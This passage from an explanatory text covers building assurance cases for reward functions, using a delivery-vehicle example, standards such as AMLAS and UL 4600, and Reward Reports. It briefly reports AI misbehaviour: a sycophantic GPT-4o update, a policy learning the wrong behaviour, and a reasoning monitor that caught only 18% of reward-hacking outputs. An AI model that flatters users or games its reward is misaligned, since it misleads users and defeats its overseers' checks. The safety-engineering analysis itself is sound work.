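Developers can at least estimate how incomplete their list of dangerous situations is. The statistician I. J. Good published a formula for this in 1953, for biologists who wanted to know how many species they had not yet seen. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 near misses and 20 of them were each the only one of their kind, there is about a 2% chance that the next near miss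 will be of a kind nobody has recorded.

That estimate covers only events that the fleet records. When the delivery vehicle passes a parked van at full speed and nobody steps out, it doesn't log the pass as a near miss, so such passes never add to the count, however many there are.

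## Building an assurance case for a reward function

Some gaps in the evidence, such as passes that a fleet never logs, will remain however carefully a developer works. The developer still has to decide whether the audits, staged crossings and near-miss reports are good enough to justify using the reward. An *assurance case*, or safety case, sets out that decision as an argument that others can check. According to *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019), the idea goes back to the Windscale nuclear accident in Britain in the late 1950s, which led the government to introduce new safety regulations.

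### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case begins with a top claim, for example that a reward function is fit for training the delivery vehicle to drive on city streets with a 40 km/h limit. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) tie such a claim to one application in one operating environment, so the same reward function would need a new case for motorways.

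No single test can establish the top claim, so the developer divides it into sub-claims that evidence can support or refute. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) contains an early example for reinforcement learning, in which a diamond marks each claim that still needs support.

A *defeater* is a doubt that would undermine part of the case if it were true. Suppose the claim is that the vehicle slows at hidden crossings, and the evidence is 299 staged passes without a failure. A full-speed pass on a real street would contradict the claim. A badly calibrated speed sensor would make the evidence unreliable. If the same white van hid the crossing in every staged pass, the evidence could be accurate and still give little reason to expect the vehicle to slow at crossings hidden by hedges.

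An assurance case usually deserves less confidence than any one of its sub-claims. If it needs six sub-claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all six hold is 74% when the doubts are independent, and can range from 70% to 95% depending on how the doubts overlap.

### What current methods require of the reward

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for one machine-learning component in six stages, from setting the scope to deployment. In the second stage, the developer turns broad safety requirements into specific, testable ones. For example, a requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing becomes a requirement to draw boxes around them that are at most 10% too large.

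AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples and has no reward function. It also takes the acceptable level of risk as given. The case for the component records the assumption that the safety requirements are correct, and the case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption. For a reward function, this leaves out the hardest part, because choosing a collision penalty already involves a judgement about acceptable risk.

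*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning. Developers must log the reward function and any separate cost function. They may use the total reward to check whether training is working, but they need other measurements to show that the vehicle is safe. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers do not see while they build the system. The method does not include a step for testing the weights in the reward.

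The example is a simulated vehicle that delivers goods. It must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The reward function adds reward for progress towards the goal and subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. One collision therefore counts as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone, and the process doesn't require anyone to justify that ratio.

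The printed formula has the wrong signs: it subtracts penalties of −0.1 and −10, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. This is probably a printing error, since the trained vehicle hit the obstacle in only 7.56% of the developers' tests. But anyone who had used the formula to compare the scores for crashing and staying parked would have noticed it.

UL 4600 (UL, 2023) is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case that considers, among other things, the effects of biased or incomplete training data and inaccurate simulations. A developer who excludes snow from the vehicle's operating domain must still argue that the vehicle will cope acceptably if unforecast snow falls during a trip. By the same logic, a developer who excluded streets with parked vans would have to show that the vehicle stays out of those streets.

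However, UL 4600 does not specify how large the penalty for a collision should be. Its scope excludes how much risk society should accept and how to compare the severity of different losses. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard defines no pass or fail criteria for safety. A developer could meet every requirement with a penalty of 10,000 or 1,000,000, provided the argument for it was acceptable.

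For road vehicles that use AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety requirements, data quality, verification and the evidence for an assurance argument. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail specific methods. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through the example of an object detector, which normally learns from labelled images rather than from a reward. Developers who train with a reward would have to add their own audit of that reward.

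*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) is the proposal that deals most directly with rewards. A Reward Report is a document that developers update for as long as a system is in use. They state what the reward measures, where those measures came from, how they scaled and combined several terms into one number, and which failures they already know about. They also list *oversight metrics*, which they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why they left them out. Sycophancy would have been an obvious oversight metric for ChatGPT in April 2025.

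The Reward Report that Gilbert and colleagues propose would have exposed the unexplained ratio of 100 to 1, because a developer would have had to write down where it came from. But a Reward Report documents a choice without testing it. A developer could fully answer the question about scaling by writing "We adjusted the weights until the vehicle drove well", which would be a poor reason to trust the reward.

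### A case for the delivery vehicle

A case for the delivery vehicle can combine these methods with the checks from a reward audit.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed the hazards | A hazard analysis and accident reports, reviewed by people who have not seen the reward | A near miss of a kind missing from the list |
| Accountable people have stated the required trade-offs | A signed rule: slow wherever keeping speed carries more than a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of hitting someone | The people who signed it reject its consequences |
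| The comparisons include the hazards | Counts for each hazard and each way the vehicle might behave there | No clip of the vehicle passing a parked van at full speed |
| The reward ranks and prices the hazards correctly | Scores for staged clips, converted into an indifference point | An indifference point of 1 in 10,000 |
| The trained policy behaves accordingly | 299 staged passes without a failure at each kind of crossing | One dry-road pass at more than 30 km/h |
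| The operator watches for situations not on the list | Speed records for all streets, and drills with an unlisted hazard | Nobody notices the drill |

The learned reward fails this assurance case in three places. Its training clips came from careful drivers, its indifference point is 1 in 10,000, and the vehicle drives past the first staged van at full speed. The developer could have found the first two faults before training any policy.

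An assurance case needs tests of both the reward function and the policy. Tests of the policy alone can miss a wrong penalty, because training on exaggerated danger can hide it. The policy still needs testing when the reward is correct, because an agent can learn the wrong behavior anyway, as the agent that ignored the moved coin did.

The signed rule needs to be tested separately, because people may agree to a number without seeing what it implies. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles makes 100,000 passes a day. If the risk at every crossing were just under 1 in 1,000,000, the fleet could keep its speed under the rule and would hit someone about every ten days. If the risk were just over the limit at every crossing, the fleet would have to slow each time, and a four-second delay per pass would add up to 111 hours a day. If the people who signed the rule find either result unacceptable, they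 have to change the rule, which also changes the "intended" penalty of 1,000,000.

### Where explanations fit

Explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. Suppose an attribution map gives a parked van little weight in the vehicle's choice of action. The developer can add pavements hidden from view to the list of hazards and stage a test in which a pedestrian crosses from behind a van. Even if the map is misleading, it does little harm, because the test shows how the vehicle behaves.

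An explanation can also support the sub-claim about how heavily the reward function penalizes risk, if it shows the risk and the penalty separately. The developer can then compare the resulting indifference point with the signed rule and use staged clips to confirm that point.

An explanation that looks reasonable should count for very little. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that followed a wrong reward. Suppose the monitor never raises a false alarm, and a developer thinks a reward is as likely to be right as wrong. One unflagged output should then raise the developer's confidence that the reward is right from 50% to only 55%. Further unflagged outputs would add less confidence than this arithmetic suggests, because the monitor tends to miss the same kinds of error each time.

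### When the checks share a source

Suppose the developer runs three checks: whether a second reward model trained on the same comparisons agrees with the first, whether the first model does well on test questions from the same raters, and whether the vehicle takes the action with the highest reward. The penalty of 10,000 could pass all three. That would show that training reproduces what is in the data, and so rule out an unlucky training run, but it would not show that the data give a collision the right weight.

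Several checks can give much less protection when they share a source. Suppose each of three checks has a 10% chance of missing a wrong penalty. If they fail independently, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each check's misses come from a flaw they all share, such as relying only on clips from careful drivers, all three miss it about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

The same thing can happen with language models. A developer may use one model to label the training comparisons, grade the test answers and propose the pass mark. If that model misses dangerous combinations of medicines, the reward function will miss them too, and neither the grades nor the pass mark will reveal the error. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a milder form of this problem, because they relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as the new reward signal.

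Current methods only partly secure independence. Imrie and colleagues hide the verification plan from the developers, but both teams work from the same safety requirements, so neither would catch a limit that is too lenient. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance on autonomous systems (SCSC, 2022) describes verification data as separate from the developers' data but "possibly overlapping". UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, that assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance.

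For the delivery vehicle, the sources can be independent of the raters' comparisons. The pass mark for speed comes from stopping distance, the hazards come from accident reports, and the people accountable for the result decide how much risk is acceptable.

### When to repeat the audit

Suppose the developer has corrected the penalty to 1,000,000 and the case has held up. Bragg and Habli point out that a safety case depends on predictions about how a system will behave and interact with its environment, so engineers must revisit it when those predictions fail. Several changes should also prompt them to revisit it before anything goes wrong.

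Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can change the penalty for lost time as well as the penalty for a collision. If it raises the penalty for slowing from 1 unit to 2 and leaves the collision penalty unchanged, the indifference point moves from a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 500,000. The vehicle would then break the signed rule at every crossing with a risk between those two figures. Scoring the staged clips again would reveal this with little effort.

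A new mix of reward signals can do the same without any change to the reward model. At the original hidden crossing, keeping speed has an expected loss of 10 units. If a new punctuality bonus increases the loss from slowing to 11 units, up from 1, the vehicle will never slow there, even though the collision penalty is unchanged. The developer therefore has to audit the combined reward rather than each signal by itself.

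Using a stronger optimiser does not change the reward function's scores, so the evidence about how the function weighs outcomes still holds. But the new policy may reach situations that no comparison covered, or switch abruptly to another strategy, as the larger traffic policies did when they stopped cars on the ramp. The developer has to check again whether the comparisons cover the situations the policy reaches, and repeat the staged crossings.

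The whole assurance case needs another review for each new operating domain. On streets with a 60 km/h speed limit, for example, the vehicle needs about 28 metres to stop in dry conditions, twice as far as from 40 km/h. A collision at the higher speed is also more likely to kill someone, so the people who signed the rule may want to make its limit stricter.

Gilbert and colleagues ask developers to name such triggers in advance. They suggest adding a safety threshold on some metric and giving a defined group of people the power to demand an audit. Keeping a case up to date is laborious, though. *ACCESS* (2024) cites research that found engineers handled the effects of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of which evidence depended on what. A developer who often retrains a reward function would need to label each result with the version tested and rerun the staged clips automatically.

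### Cost, disputes and paperwork

A full assurance case takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, reports that the AMLAS process produced 34 pieces of safety evidence for a single component. Not every reward function needs that much evidence. SCSC lets developers argue that an objective needs only superficial treatment in their application, and a reward function for recommending films hardly needs 299 staged trials. The effort is easier to justify for a vehicle fleet that would hit someone about once a day if its reward function had the wrong penalty.

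Disputes over whose trade-offs should count are harder to resolve. A parent near the crossing, a customer waiting for a parcel and the company's accountant may each want a different limit. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking risk criteria from existing systems, established standards and the views of stakeholders. These sources can conflict, and no assurance method can settle the dispute. But every reward function already makes some trade-off, and without a signed rule that trade-off may depend on how often raters click the wrong button. A signed rule at least lets people know what to object to and whom to hold responsible.

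Adopting the strictest limit anyone proposes would avoid some disagreement, but it has drawbacks. Bragg and Habli warn that an overly protective reward can remove much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, and that excessive constraints can sometimes make a system less safe overall. For example, a delivery vehicle that crawls past every parked car might tempt drivers behind it to overtake dangerously.

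The charge that safety cases become paperwork has a precedent. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work had become a box-ticking exercise. A developer whose system has passed hidden crossings for years without incident could easily make the same assumption.

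Checking that a document is complete does not prevent this. The example by Imrie and colleagues contains all the required parts, but in addition to the reversed signs, it swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, the formal check therefore requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The developers also treated an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones as meeting the limit of 20, although many missions could have exceeded it.

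One remedy is to require people to look for defeaters and to write down, before collecting evidence, what would refute each sub-claim. This does not seem common, at least in published work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and often found partial cases that mentioned no defeaters. It ended up with six usable safety arguments, including some by its own team. Companies may privately record more doubts than researchers publish.

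There is little evidence that assurance cases find faults. SCSC acknowledges that its objectives have a much stronger basis in theory than in practice. The example by Imrie and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. The simulated vehicle passed the general tests, but the verification team also ran 250 missions that began close to an obstacle. In those, it averaged 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, over the limit of 20, and reached its goal in 57.6% of missions instead of the required 60%. The lower goal rate could be due to chance, since it was only six missions short of the requirement. The researchers concluded that the vehicle had not met its requirements and should not be deployed.

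A team without an assurance case could have run the targeted test that found this problem. The assurance case supplied the limit of 20 steps, which the team had set before training began. Without that limit, nobody would have had an agreed reason to call 23.48 a failure.
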